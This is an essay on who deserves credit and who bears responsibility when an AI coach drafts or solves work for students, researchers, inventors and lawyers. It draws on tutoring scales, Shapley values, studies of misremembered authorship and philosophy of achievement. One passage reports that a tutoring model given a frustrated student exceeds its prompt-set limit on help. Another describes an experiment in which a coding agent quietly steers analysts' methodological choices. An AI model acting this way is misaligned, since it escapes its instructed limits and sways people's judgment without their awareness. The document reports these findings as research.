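# Credit and responsibility when an AI coach does most of the work

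## What an AI coach does and what has to be attributed

An AI coach is an AI system that hints, corrects, explains, drafts or solves for a person who will put their name to the result. That person may be a student handing in an essay, a researcher submitting a paper, an inventor applying for a patent or a lawyer filing a document in court. Other people treat the result as that person's work. They award a grade, a job or a legal right based on it, and they ask that person to explain if it turns out to be wrong. Giving the person credit and holding them responsible both become harder to justify, or at least need a new justification, when the coach supplied most of the ideas and the text. What may the person then claim credit for, and what must they answer for?

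Knowing that someone "used an AI coach" tells us very little about how much that person did, because even a single program can coach in very different ways. In *An exploratory behavioral and electroencephalographic study of artificial intelligence-assisted learning modes* (2026), a study of high-school students, the experimenters turned one chatbot into a tutor, a collaborator or a solver by changing a few lines of instruction. They told the tutor to ask guiding questions and withhold the final answer, and the solver to give the full solution without explaining it. Products vary as much. Codio's *Virtual Coach*, an add-on for programming courses, explains error messages and suggests next steps but gives no solutions. The engineering students in *Can AI Chatbots Provide Coaching in Engineering?* (2026) use general chatbots as informal coaches for anything from debugging to stress.

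### Five steps of help

Researchers who study tutoring have long graded help by how much it leaves the learner to do. *Data-Driven Hints in Intelligent Tutoring Systems* (2026), for instance, separates hints about the next step and hints about strategy from the "bottom-out" hint, which simply hands the answer to a student who is stuck. For work that goes beyond classroom exercises, five steps are enough:

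1. Hint: the coach points to a concept, a source or a next move, and the person does the work.
2. Correction: the person has already made something, and the coach marks or repairs its faults.
3. Worked explanation: the coach shows how to do the task, or one like it, and the person still has to apply the method.
4. Draft: the coach produces the text, code or design, and the person edits it.
5. Finished result: the coach produces the whole thing, and the person submits it more or less as it stands.

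Some scales divide the lower end more finely. *Teaching a Large Language Model Tutor to Withhold the Answer* (Pisan, 2026) describes a tutor for university programming courses with eight levels of help, from encouragement with no new content to a complete program that compiles. The first five levels allow no code. The sixth gives a worked example on a different problem, and the seventh gives an outline of the solution with its key lines left blank.

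The higher levels of AI help matter more for attribution, but tutoring scales tend to be coarse there. *LLM Pedagogical Behavior in AI Tutoring Interactions* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2026) uses five levels (minimal, prompting, hinting, explaining, solving), and the top level covers every complete solution that a student could use directly. It cannot separate a draft from a finished result, because that depends on what the student does after reading the reply. Tian and Narayanan (2026) make this distinction for research papers in *From Formulation to Articulation*, a study of AI-assisted work in information theory. They separate papers whose final text comes from the AI, with at most a brief human review, from papers whose authors have edited and reorganised the AI's prose.

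By default, a general-purpose assistant quickly moves to the top of the scale of help. Lee and colleagues classified 14,637 replies that a chatbot gave to 203 students on an introductory AI course at a US university in 2024 and 2025. The chatbot's only standing instruction was to be a helpful assistant. About 55% of the replies were complete solutions, another 40% were explanations, and 2.3% were prompts or hints. The true share of solutions was probably higher, because in a comparison with human judgments on 300 replies, the automatic classifier mistook solutions for explanations 57 times and explanations for solutions 9 times. The study covered one course and a model that is now old, so the exact percentages are a poor guide to other settings. But keeping an assistant to a lower level of help takes deliberate engineering. Pisan reports that a prompt alone does not reliably stop a capable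 model from giving a frustrated student more help than intended. The remedy was to set the limit in ordinary program code that does not read the student's messages, so nothing the student writes can change it.

A single project can also use several steps at once. *The Agentic Researcher* (2026), a guide for mathematicians and machine-learning researchers, describes five levels of AI involvement and notes that the same person may work at different levels on different tasks. The scale records the form that help took, so a high step does not necessarily mean a large share of the achievement. Tian and Narayanan note that a short lemma (a minor result used on the way to a theorem) may deserve prominent disclosure if it removed the main obstacle. A one-line hint could also remove that obstacle.

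### How far up the scale coaches now reach

By late 2026 AI systems were completing the fifth step in mathematics, in software and, less dependably, in legal drafting. Etingof and Gerovitch write in *Mathematics of the Future* (2026) that language models can produce a decent and sometimes excellent mathematical result within an hour, with little or no intervention by a mathematician. In November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers, with the company's model Claude. Pagel writes in *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?* (2026) that the announcement was four pages long and came with a formal proof of 17 million lines in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

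Opus 4.6, one of Anthropic's earlier models, solved 14 of 19 software tasks that would take a person more than eight hours, at least on some attempts, according to *I underestimated AI capabilities again*. Google's chief executive said AI generated 75% of the company's new code in April, up from 50% the previous autumn, according to EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026). Google's engineers still have to approve that code. Human review has become the bottleneck across the 718 firms in Chen and Stratton's *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (2026), because reviews take longer and more of the code needs revision after firms adopt AI agents.

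Law lags the other two, at least on whole tasks. AI already does very well at the third step. *AI beat law professors in 75% of blind matchups, Stanford finds* (Toohey, 2026) describes a test in which sixteen professors answered 40 questions on contract law and then graded answers without knowing who or what had written them. They preferred the AI's answer in three quarters of nearly 3,000 comparisons. Drafting products are also on sale. Microsoft launched one in October, becoming the fourth large AI company in five months to enter the legal market, according to *Microsoft Launches Copilot for Legal* (Ambrogi, 2026). Yet on a benchmark of complete legal assignments, the best model met every requirement on only about 25% of tasks in October, up from 7% in May, according to *AI, Specialization, and the Organization of Knowledge Work* (Zhang, Esposito and Yang, 2026). A lawyer can get a finished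 brief from a coach but, on these figures, should expect something in it to need fixing.

### Seven things that "who did it?" can ask

Tian and Narayanan complain that the sentence "the AI proved the theorem" hides too many differences to be very useful. "She wrote it with AI" has the same problem. Someone who asks who did a piece of work may be asking any of seven questions, which different people are responsible for answering.

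| Notion | What it means | Who usually settles it |
|---|---|---|
| Contribution | What a participant causally added to a result, whether or not it earns praise | Anyone with good enough records |
| Credit | The praise, standing or reward a person deserves for a good result | Colleagues, readers, prize committees |
| Authorship | The status of being named as the one who made a work and answers for it | Journals and publishers |
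| Inventorship | The legal status of having conceived what a patent claims | Patent offices and courts |
| Competence | A person's reliable ability to do a kind of task under stated conditions, with or without tools | Examiners and employers |
| Accountability | The duty to explain a result, correct it and bear the consequences if it is wrong | Whoever relied on the result, or a body acting for them |
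| Liability | A legal duty to pay for, or otherwise make good, harm caused to another | Courts |

Contribution is the simplest of the seven because it is a matter of cause and effect, so a machine can contribute as readily as a person. Later work by someone else doesn't transfer it to them. If an AI supplied a key lemma and the authors later checked it line by line, the paper is better verified, but, as Tian and Narayanan point out, the lemma still came from the AI. Credit adds a judgment about what someone deserves, and philosophers disagree about what it takes to deserve credit.

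Authorship and inventorship seem similar but have different requirements. An author both makes a work and takes responsibility for it. The Committee on Publication Ethics, whose position most publishers follow, excludes AI tools from authorship because they cannot take responsibility for what they submit. *Authorship in the AI Age* (2026), a post on the theoretical computer science blog Computational Complexity, describes the policy. Inventorship depends on conception, which in US patent law means forming in the mind a definite and permanent idea of the complete, working invention. A technician who spends two years building what someone else conceived does not become an inventor through that work, however large the contribution.

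Unlike the other things to be attributed, competence concerns a person rather than any one result. A good result is evidence of competence only to the extent that we know how it came about.

Accountability and liability both concern things going wrong, and people often confuse them. A scientist who finds a mistake in a published paper, explains it and withdraws the paper has been accountable, but may owe nobody money. A hospital may be liable for a nurse's error that none of its directors could have explained. Cohen Ganot (2025), in *Scientific Muse and Misuse*, observes that research on generative AI has mostly treated copyright authorship and liability for harm as separate issues. Descriptions of AI-assisted science already assume that the notions can be separated. At the middle level of the five-level autonomy scale in *AutoResearch AI* (2026), for example, the AI carries out substantial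 parts of the research, while humans verify the work and remain accountable for it.

### Ghostwriters, supervisors and law partners

People received authorship for work that others contributed long before AI. J.R. Moehringer, a Pulitzer Prize winner, wrote the tennis player Andre Agassi's memoir *Open*. He declined Agassi's offer of a co-author credit, but later shouted at the television for Agassi to say his name while Agassi took the praise on a talk show. *Assisted Authorship*, an essay on a personal website, tells the story and adds that nobody calls Agassi a fraud. Moehringer contributed the writing, but the authorship was Agassi's. This troubles few readers, perhaps because they buy a tennis player's memoir to learn about his life and draw no conclusions about whether he can write. If Agassi had submitted a ghostwritten thesis, contribution and authorship would have been split in the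 same way, but an examiner would have relied on his having written it himself.

A thesis supervisor often supplies the question, and sometimes the idea that makes the thesis work. The university still gives the degree to the student, because the degree certifies what the student can do. A senior researcher can also get credit for a student's idea. Centre for AI in Education's *Who Gets Credit for the Idea in the Age of Generative AI?* (2026) describes a doctoral student who frames a grant proposal but is not eligible to lead it, so the idea is recorded as the senior researcher's. The Centre expects AI to make such cases more common, since it speeds up turning an idea overheard in a meeting into a polished document. In many sciences the supervisor is also listed as senior author on the student's papers, despite having written little of the text. In *Authorship without writing*, Hurshman, Porsdam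 Mann and colleagues (2025) use the example of the senior author to argue that someone who directs a language model can meet the existing criteria for authorship, and that anyone who dislikes this result will have to change the criteria.

Law firms divide these notions differently. An associate, a junior lawyer, researches and writes a brief, and a partner reads and signs it. Under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a lawyer who presents a brief to a US federal court, for example by signing it, certifies after a reasonable inquiry that its legal arguments have a proper basis. Even if the partner changed only a few words, the judge will direct questions to the partner, and an injured client will probably sue the firm. The associate still has some responsibility, because the rules of the profession bind junior lawyers too.

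All three arrangements include a second person who can ask for credit, waive it or take part of the blame. With an AI coach, there is no such person. *Authorship in the AI Age*, a post on Computational Complexity, describes a thought experiment in which you write a paper by email with a student, each putting in equal effort, and then discover that the student was mostly pasting your messages into ChatGPT and sending back the replies. The post concludes that the student should come off the paper, but that it would feel strange to publish it as yours alone. The contributions are the same as before, but half of them now belong to no one who could sign the paper.

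### A student, a chemist and a lawyer

A master's student might choose a thesis topic, collect the sources, and have the coach write most of one chapter, including its central argument, before editing the text and submitting it. If the examiners pass the thesis, the university awards a degree. A degree, like a licence or certificate, is a credential that certifies to third parties that its holder has a certain competence. Employers cannot examine every applicant themselves, so they rely on the university to have done it. The thesis matters to them mainly as evidence about the person, and some academics already trust such evidence less. Etingof and Gerovitch want mathematics departments to stop treating papers alone as decisive in hiring and to give more weight to talks, discussion and oral examination.

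A chemist at a drug company gives an AI coach the structure of a protein and a list of the properties a drug would need. The coach proposes a molecule that nobody has made before. The chemist sees promise in it, synthesises it and finds that it works, and the company applies for a patent. A patent lets its owner stop others from making, using or selling the invention, generally for twenty years from the application. In exchange, the public gets a description full enough for a skilled reader to make and use the invention. The document also names the inventors, but a competitor who reads it to learn about the molecule gets no assurance that they are good chemists.

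The third person is a lawyer with a client in a civil suit. The lawyer enters the facts, and the coach drafts a brief with arguments and precedents. The lawyer then reads, edits, signs and files it. A professional licence is a credential, like a degree, but it also permits the holder to do work that the law forbids to others and imposes duties that last for the whole career. A licensing body can suspend or disbar a lawyer who breaches them. Clients can therefore count on a minimum of competence and have somewhere to complain.

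The student and the lawyer both received a draft on the five-step scale. The chemist is harder to place because the coach supplied a finished idea, but the chemist did all the laboratory work that showed it was good. Each of them would move on the scale if the facts were slightly different, for example if the student had argued with the coach for a month and rewritten every paragraph, if the chemist had picked the molecule out of two hundred suggestions, or if the lawyer had filed the brief without reading it.

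## Measuring who did most of the work

The chemist's coach proposed a molecule in seconds, and the chemist may then have spent months making and testing it. If we count hours, the chemist did nearly all the work, but without the coach there might have been no drug at all. Hours worked and the difference the coach made are both reasonable measures of who did most of the work, and they lead to different answers from the same facts.

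We can measure each party's share of the text or the time, what each could have done alone, or what would be lost without each one. A fourth measure is the Shapley value, a formula from game theory that averages what a party adds over every order in which the parties could have joined.

### Words and hours

A finished text often doesn't show how much of it an AI wrote. The Italian author Andrea Colamedici wrote the book *Hypnocracy* with AI and published it under an invented name. Some of its paragraphs blend machine output with his ideas and revisions. *Beyond AI-Generated Labels* (2026) argues that a watermark, a hidden pattern that marks text as AI-generated, could not measure the balance of human and AI input in such a book, because it would flag certain passages or miss the AI entirely if enough editing had broken the pattern. *Beyond Better Ideas* (2026) compared research proposals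 from all-human teams with proposals from teams that included an AI, and found that the two sets overlapped so much that their origin was only partly detectable.

Even with a full log of every keystroke, word counts would give almost no weight to ideas. A three-word suggestion can determine the argument of a 10,000-word chapter, but it would count as 0.03% of the work. The Centre for AI in Education uses the term "conceptual labour" for framing a problem or making the connection that gives a project its direction, and warns that academic records capture it less well than drafting or coding.

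Counting hours overstates the student's share of the work, because AI coaches are fast. A student who spends two weeks editing a chapter that the coach wrote in a minute has put in more than 99% of the hours.

Some users seem to care more about who writes first than about how much each side contributes, and neither count captures that order. *PeerPen* (2026) describes an AI writing aid for people who give mental health support to their peers online. One user who wrote a reply first and then had the AI strengthen it called the result "about a 50-50 effort". Two others felt that they were only cleaning up the system's text, and one of them would have preferred to write first and let the AI refine. These are a few interview comments, but they suggest that even an accurate percentage would leave out something people care about.

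### What would have happened otherwise

The other three measures compare what happened with what would have happened without one of the parties. As an invented example, suppose a person alone would solve a problem with probability 0.05, an AI coach alone with probability 0.60, and the two together with probability 0.90.

If we measure the person's share by what they could do alone, it is 0.05 out of 0.90, or about 6%. If we measure it by what would be lost without them, it is 0.30 out of 0.90, or about 33%, because the chance of success would fall from 0.90 to 0.60.

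The Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953, combines these two figures. Imagine that the parties join the project one at a time, and note how much each adds on arrival. With two parties there are only two orders. A person who arrives first adds their solo chance of success. A person who arrives second adds the difference between the joint chance and the AI's solo chance. Write p for the person's chance alone, a for the AI's chance alone and b for the chance of both together. Then:

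Person's Shapley value = ½ × [p + (b − a)]

AI's Shapley value = ½ × [a + (b − p)]

The person gets ½ × [0.05 + 0.30] = 0.175, which is 19% of 0.90. The AI gets 0.725, or 81%.

| Measure (invented figures) | Person's share | AI's share | Person's share if the AI alone reaches 0.85 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What each could do alone | 6% | 67% | 6% |
| What is lost without each | 33% | 94% | 6% |
| Shapley value | 19% | 81% | 6% |

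Only the Shapley shares add up to 100%. The solo shares add up to 72% because they leave out whatever the two achieve only by working together. The losses add up to 128% because they count that part twice. The extreme case is a safe that needs two keys. Neither keyholder can open it without the other, so each has a solo share of 0% and a loss of 100%. The Shapley value gives each of them 50%.

Shapley also proved that no other rule meets four conditions at once: the shares add up to the total, a party that never adds anything gets nothing, parties that always add the same amount get the same share, and the shares for two separate tasks can be added together. These properties make the formula a good way to divide a total, but the result doesn't describe what happened in a particular project, because the parties joined in one order and the formula gives equal weight to an order that never occurred.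 All three measures in the table are also based on probabilities, so they can't show whether the person supplied the decisive step or did nothing useful on a particular occasion.

A bigger difficulty is that "the AI alone" is ambiguous, because a coach does nothing until someone prompts it. If removing the person means that nobody types a prompt, the AI's solo chance of success is zero, the loss without the person is 100%, and the person's Shapley share rises to 53%. The 0.60 figure makes sense only if someone else, perhaps with no special skill, pastes in the problem and copies out the answer. If a capable colleague took the person's place, the person's share would probably be even smaller. Anyone who quotes a percentage should therefore say who they assume would replace the person.

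### Credit when the tools improve

The last column of the table shows the shares if a new version of the AI can solve the problem alone with probability 0.85, while the joint chance stays at 0.90. The person's share was already 6% on the solo measure, and it now falls to 6% on the other two as well, even though the person did nothing different. A better AI might also raise the joint chance, but the person's share still falls on those two measures unless the joint chance rises by about as much as the AI's solo chance. With 0.85 for the AI and 0.98 for both, the person's share is 13% on the loss measure and 9% on the Shapley value.

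In *Evaluating mathematical merit* (August 2026), the mathematician Qi Guo of Renmin University of China proposes to subtract from a paper every component that standard AI tools could reproduce, "even if a human happened to perform that component manually". Guo compares these tools to high-speed rail, which takes a mathematician much further but does not choose the destination. Credit would go to what is left after the subtraction: choosing the problem, making a decisive observation or reformulation, creating concepts, organising a theory and taking responsibility for the mathematics.

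Guo proposes applying the loss measure to each component of a paper, using standard tools in place of whatever AI the author used, if any. Guo favors the same baseline for every paper partly because it doesn't require anyone to infer hidden AI use from prose style, which Guo doesn't think can be done reliably. An author gains nothing by hiding that a tool found the counterexample, because the counterexample would not have counted anyway.

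There is a case for giving less credit for the same act as tools improve. Universities and funders award posts and grants partly on the basis of papers, and it makes sense to spend that money on work that machines can't do. Academic credit also already depends on what others have done. The second person to prove a theorem gets much less credit than the first, even if they worked just as hard and knew nothing of the earlier proof.

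On the other hand, the proof was as difficult for the person as it would have been a year earlier, and showed as much skill. Guo's rule also needs to specify which date's tools count. If a hiring committee subtracts whatever the tools can do on the day it meets, a proof from 2023 loses value every time a company releases a new model. It seems much fairer to use the tools that existed when the author did the work. Even then, two people who prove similar lemmas by hand a year apart may get very different credit. That difference is easier to accept if credit measures how much mathematics gained from the person's involvement than if it rewards skill or effort. It is a separate question whether any such share can settle what a person deserves.

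Subtracting piece by piece can also remove too much credit. Suppose a proof has ten steps and a tool can reproduce each of them nine times out of ten. Each step seems like something to subtract, but the tool would complete all ten only about 35% of the time if its failures are independent. Guo's credit for organising a theory may cover some of the difference. But choosing the problem earns little credit when the problem is as famous as the Riemann hypothesis, and AI systems may also come to choose problems well. The rule works best for judging what a paper adds now and is a poor way to judge how good its author is.

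### Asking the person

Outsiders can rarely rerun a project without the AI, so in practice they usually ask the person how much of the work was theirs. *Feels like thinking* (Requarth, 2026) begins with two men whose newspaper articles an AI detector scored as 100% AI-generated. The investor Stanley Druckenmiller acknowledged using AI but said "It's my message." Santiago Schnell, then provost of Dartmouth College, said that he developed the ideas and arguments himself and decided what appeared in the final text. Requarth interprets both as saying that a machine wrote the words but the ideas were their own, and asks whether a person can know that.

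The essay cites an experiment at Anthropic as evidence. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin had 50 analysts use an AI coding agent to evaluate an advice programme for a fictional farming cooperative. The analysts were trained in causal inference, the branch of statistics that tries to separate causes from correlations. They had to make four choices about method, each with two defensible options, and then recommend whether to expand the programme or end it. For example, they could measure crop yield per hectare or per dollar of operating costs, and weight the results by farm or by production (Turner, 2026, *AI advice and expert judgment*). For each choice, a secret coin flip determined which option the agent would favour, and the agent then made the best honest case for it.

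The analysts chose the agent's option 86% of the time on the four questions of method, compared with the 50% expected by chance. If the coin had landed the other way, about seven in ten of those choices would have changed too, assuming that nobody picked an option to defy the agent. The agent's effect on the final recommendation was weaker, at 17 percentage points, and could have been due to chance. The researchers registered their analysis plan in advance, but Cornelißen (2026) notes in *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* that the first 17 participants had already started by then.

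Afterwards, more than half of the analysts rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. When they explained their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, and only 15% mentioned the agent. Turner concludes that asking people how much they relied on AI does not fully measure its influence.

That conclusion seems right, but these results don't show that the analysts were mistaken about where their ideas came from. Someone asked to justify a statistical method will normally give arguments for it, and has no particular reason to mention who suggested them. The analysts also remembered most of their decisions accurately. Herdağdelen and colleagues leave open whether the agent persuaded the analysts or they merely went along with it, and an analyst who found the argument convincing might fairly call the decision their own. There is no correct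 answer to check "more mine than the agent's" against.

The trial also gives a rare real figure for what is lost without the AI. Serious flaws in method or code affected 55% of the analyses done without AI and 6% of those done with it, according to IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), a Chinese technology news report. But 新智元's *现实版“思想钢印”！Anthropic惊悚实验曝光，86%顶尖专家关键决策被AI控制* (2026) reports that only eleven analysts worked without AI and that they had chosen to do so, so the groups may have differed in other ways. Without a matching figure for the agent working alone, we can't calculate what the analysts added or either party's Shapley value.

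People denied outside influence on their judgment long before they had AI agents. The Transmitter describes an experiment in which researchers showed estate agents and students houses with manipulated asking prices. The false prices swayed both groups' valuations equally. The students admitted this, while the estate agents largely insisted that they had relied on the property and their professional judgment.

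### Remembering whose idea it was

To test whether people misremember where an idea came from, researchers need a record of its actual source. Zindulka, Goller and colleagues (2025) created such a record for *The AI Memory Gap*. They asked 184 adults in the United States and Britain for five short ideas on each of eight problems, such as plastic waste in the ocean, and then for a sentence about each of the 40 ideas. Participants produced half of the ideas and half of the sentences alone, and took the rest from a chatbot. The software blocked the chatbot when they were supposed to work alone, and let them delete text but not type when they were supposed to use the chatbot.

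About a week later, without warning, the participants saw their 40 sentences mixed with 20 they had never seen. For each sentence they remembered working on, they said whether the idea and the sentence were their own work or came with AI support.

| Source of the idea | Source of the sentence | Correct about the idea | Correct about the sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | Person | 92% | 92% |
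| AI | Person | 38% | 79% |
| Person | AI | 64% | 80% |
| AI | AI | 79% | 89% |

Participants were worst at identifying the source of an idea when the AI had suggested it and they had written it up. They wrongly claimed 62% of these ideas as their own, which is worse than random guessing. Their average confidence was 80 out of 100, compared with 85 when they had done everything alone. For these AI ideas, they were slightly more confident when they were wrong than when they were right.

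Source monitoring is the ability to identify where a memory came from. When it fails, a person may mistake someone else's idea for a new one of their own, which the Donders Institute's *Cryptomnesia* describes as a form of accidental plagiarism. People judge where something came from partly by what they remember of making it. Zindulka and colleagues suggest that working on an idea may make it feel self-generated because an idea, unlike a sentence, has no wording or style to reveal its origin. When their participants had forgotten the source, they tended to guess that an idea was their own and that a sentence was the AI's.

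Participants also made the opposite error, crediting the AI with 36% of their own ideas when it had written the sentence. This matters for the defence that Druckenmiller and Schnell offered. If half of the ideas came from the AI, as in the experiment, then by the rates in the table the claim "the idea was mine" would be right about 76% of the time when the AI wrote the words, but only about 60% when the person did. Someone who admits that a machine did the writing may therefore be more reliable about whose ideas they were than someone who wrote every word after brainstorming with a chatbot.

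The exact rates probably don't carry over to a thesis or a patent. Ideas in this experiment were about three words long, each participant had to remember 40 of them, and nobody could look at the chat history. Someone who worked on one central argument for months would surely remember more about it. But they would also have spent months developing it, and developing the AI's ideas is what led participants to claim them.

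### Feeling like the owner

Psychological ownership, the feeling that something is "mine" regardless of legal or recorded ownership, can differ from the authorship people declare. *The AI Ghostwriter Effect* (Draxler, Werner and colleagues, 2023) reports two studies, with 30 and 96 participants, of postcard-style personal messages generated by GPT-3, an early language model. Participants did not consider themselves the owners or authors of the AI's text, yet they tended not to declare the AI as author when publishing it. They knew the text wasn't theirs, so forgetting the AI's role does not explain the omission. They felt more ownership when they had more influence over the text, but matching it to their own writing style made no difference. Both studies came before the main publishers' rules on crediting AI, so people may declare its use more often today.

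A more recent study found the same loss of attachment. Psychologists at the University of Essex asked 651 people to think of one thing they had made alone and one they had made with AI, and to rate on a seven-point scale whether each "contains love". The solo work averaged 5.60 and the AI-assisted work 3.92, according to SmarterArticles' *AI Helped You Make It* (2026). The AI-assisted work also felt less authentic and less like an expression of its maker. Since people chose their own examples, they may have used AI for things that already mattered less to them.

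People usually feel more ownership the more they put in. *Where Do I 'Add the Egg'?* (2025) reviews research that found people feel less ownership when they write less. In *Interaction Techniques that Encourage Longer Prompts Can Improve Psychological Ownership* (2025), people who wrote longer prompts felt more ownership of the stories the AI produced. But a longer prompt is a larger contribution only if it changes the story. If a one-line request would have produced much the same story, the extra typing increases the person's share of the text and their feeling of ownership, but not how much the story depends on them.

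A record of the process would help when memory fails. Zindulka and colleagues recommend that writing software show which passages came from the AI, and that teachers and reviewers ask for these logs along with the finished work. For disclosure statements in papers, a log is safer than an author's recollection months later. It would also show who first typed an idea, but not how much the advice mattered, because an analyst who accepts the agent's suggestion might have chosen the same method anyway. Herdağdelen and colleagues could measure the agent's influence only because they had randomised its advice across many decisions. They could not tell whether the advice had changed any single decision, since an analyst who ignored the agent completely would still have agreed with it about half the time.

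## Whether a coached person deserves credit

Even if a perfect log showed that a student supplied 30% of the ideas in a thesis chapter and the AI coach supplied the rest, we would still have to decide how much praise the student deserves for that 30%. *When No One Owns the Judgment* (2026) argues that a record of who contributed what cannot determine whether the AI's part should reduce a professional's credit, because that depends on the obligations and norms of the setting.

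Blame isn't proportional to a person's share of the work either. If the coach put both a brilliant argument and an invented source in the chapter, and the student only skimmed it before handing it in, most examiners would hesitate to praise the student for the argument, but few would hesitate to blame them for the source. Porsdam Mann, Earp and colleagues (2023) argue in *Generative AI entails a credit–blame asymmetry* that this difference is justified. Their thesis, which *The Ethics of Generative AI* (2025) calls influential, is that using AI makes credit harder to earn but leaves the standard for blame unchanged.

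### The argument in steps

John Danaher, one of the co-authors, quotes the core of the argument in a blog post, also called *Generative AI Entails a Credit-Blame Asymmetry* (2023). It runs roughly as follows:

1. To deserve credit for a good result, a person must put in some effort, show some talent or make some sacrifice.
2. Generative AI lets people produce good results with less of all three.
3. To deserve blame for a bad result, a person need only have caused it on purpose, recklessly or negligently.
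4. People who use AI can still do any of these.
5. So AI "elevates the bar for earning credit", while the standard for blame stays the same.

Earning credit takes effort, talent or sacrifice, with or without AI. A good result used to be strong evidence that its maker had shown at least one of these, but it is much weaker evidence when the maker had an AI coach. Carelessness, on the other hand, has always been enough to produce a bad result.

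Someone who uses AI may also have to take more care under the same standard for blame. Negligence means failing to take reasonable care, and how much care is reasonable depends on the tool. A student can usually rely on a standard encyclopedia for a date, but a student who knows that chatbots invent sources ought to look up any source a chatbot gives. An AI coach might also make a mistake that even a careful expert would miss. The user would then not be negligent, and there might be a responsibility gap, a harm for which we cannot fairly hold any human responsible because nobody could foresee or control the machine's behaviour. The argument therefore works well for careless users but is of little help in judging careful ones.

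### Achievement gaps

If people deserve less credit for what they produce with AI, there will be valuable results for which no human deserves full credit. In *Automation, work and the achievement gap*, Danaher and Nyholm (2020) call this an achievement gap. They begin with Lee Sedol, an 18-time world champion at the board game Go, who lost 4–1 to DeepMind's program AlphaGo in 2016. He retired in 2019, saying he could no longer compete with the machines.

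Danaher and Nyholm judge an achievement by weighing four things: how valuable the result is, how much the person, rather than luck, caused it, how much effort, time, attention and stress it took, and whether the person acted voluntarily. They argue that automation tends to leave humans with less valuable tasks, make those tasks less demanding and weaken the causal link between the person and the result.

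A person can be necessary to a result without achieving it. A lottery winner had to buy a ticket to win, but we don't normally say that they achieved their wealth. A student who gets a chapter from an AI coach with a one-line request is in a similar position, except that a good coach succeeds reliably. The student's abilities don't explain why the chapter is good, even though its quality isn't a matter of luck.

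How much credit a coached person deserves depends partly on who plans and who carries out the plan. In what Danaher and Nyholm call supervisory collaboration, the human plans and the machine executes. In order-following collaboration, the machine plans and the human executes, as when a warehouse worker walks a route that an algorithm chose. They think supervisors keep much more of the achievement. A chemist who makes a molecule that an AI coach proposed also seems to be following orders, but loses much less credit than the warehouse worker, because making a compound that nobody has made before can take a great deal of skill and independent judgment. Supervisors can also lose some credit. AlphaGo's designers built and supervised it, but its moves surprised them, and Danaher and Nyholm deny that the designers were responsible for any particular winning move.

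Other philosophers doubt that the gap is so serious. In *The achievement gap thesis reconsidered*, Scripter (2024) separates a weak version of the thesis, that automation may open some achievement gaps, from a stronger one about the loss of achievement at work overall. The weak version can be true even if people find new things to achieve. *Workplace automation without achievement gaps*, a reply to Danaher and Nyholm, accepts that automation threatens meaningful work but argues that the claim about gaps rests on conceptual ambiguities.

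The two kinds of gap also differ in their practical effects. A responsibility gap leaves an injured person with nobody to hold responsible. An achievement gap need not injure anyone, since a drug cures as many patients whether or not a chemist deserves praise for it. But it is a loss to people who wanted to achieve something themselves, and perhaps to the universities and employers that use achievements to decide whom to appoint.

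### Effort and competence

The philosopher Gwen Bradford gives the most detailed account of what an achievement is in her 2015 book *Achievement*. She argues that it is a difficult activity that competently causes a product. Von Kriegstein (2016), in *Review of Gwen Bradford*, explains both conditions.

Bradford argues that difficulty depends only on how much effort the person has to make. Tying shoelaces is easy for most people but difficult for someone who has recently lost a hand. Only effort above a certain intensity counts, because otherwise a very long, easy task could be more difficult than an hour of exhausting work. A month of idle prompting would therefore not be difficult, but a month of arguing with the coach and rewriting every paragraph might be.

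Competent causation means, roughly, that the person has enough justified true beliefs about how their actions bring about the product. A belief counts for more if it covers more of the causal chain, and building a robot competently takes more such beliefs than tying a shoe. A student who rejected three drafts and made the coach answer an objection knows a good deal about how the chapter took shape, while a student who typed one line knows little more than that the coach usually writes good chapters. If the second student then studied the chapter until they could defend every step, coming to understand the argument might be an achievement, but they would still not have produced the argument competently.

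This condition would be far too strict if it required people to know how a language model works inside. A review of Bradford's book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews raises the same problem about cars, with the question of whether an in-depth theoretical understanding of internal combustion makes anyone a more competent driver. Beyond a certain point, it probably doesn't. A competent user of an AI coach needs to know where it tends to fail, what to ask for and how to tell a good answer from a bad one.

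Bradford's other condition, difficulty, has a bigger problem. Von Kriegstein points out that if only effort counts, the swimmer Michael Phelps achieved no more by winning Olympic gold than a third-grader who struggles to swim a mile. The review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews describes a poet who writes superb short poems in bursts of inspiration, with little practice and no exertion of will. The poems still seem to be achievements. Bradford can answer that they would be difficult for most writers, but the reviewer replies that the value of an achievement is supposed to come from someone actually exercising their will.

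Porsdam Mann and colleagues avoid this problem by accepting talent as an alternative to effort, but this also limits what their argument proves. AI reduces the effort and talent a result requires, though a person may still bring more of both than they needed. Using a coach therefore doesn't show that someone deserves no credit, only that we can't tell from the quality of the result whether they deserve any.

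Under Bradford's account, unlike Guo's rule for mathematical papers, work done by hand keeps its value when tools improve. But Danaher and Nyholm, drawing on work by Maslen, Savulescu and Hunt, note that nobody earns extra praise by making a task arbitrarily harder, and that finding an easier way can itself be an achievement. Refusing to use a coach serves a purpose if the aim is to learn or to test oneself, but it is closer to arbitrary if the aim is only to find out whether a theorem is true.

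### Asking for directions

Philosophers who study knowledge have argued for years about a similar case, in which a person is right mainly because someone else was. Ernest Sosa and John Greco hold that knowledge is a kind of achievement, and that you know something when you are right because of your own ability. Greco compares this to baseball, according to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews. When Derek Jeter hits a hard line drive, we credit his skill. On this view, a lucky guess is not knowledge because, like a lucky swing, it doesn't show ability.

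Jennifer Lackey rejects this view with a counterexample, which she set out in *Why we don't deserve credit for everything we know* (2007) and defended against replies in *Knowledge and credit* (2008). In the example, Morris has just arrived at the railway station in Chicago and asks the first adult he sees how to get to the Sears Tower. The passer-by, a lifelong resident, tells him it is two blocks east. Morris believes her and now knows where the tower is. But he is right because she knows the city well, and his own abilities have very little to do with it.

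If Lackey is right, a person can learn something from a coach without deserving credit for getting it right. A student who asks why a statistical test doesn't suit some data and gets a correct answer may then know the reason, but praising the student for working it out would be a mistake.

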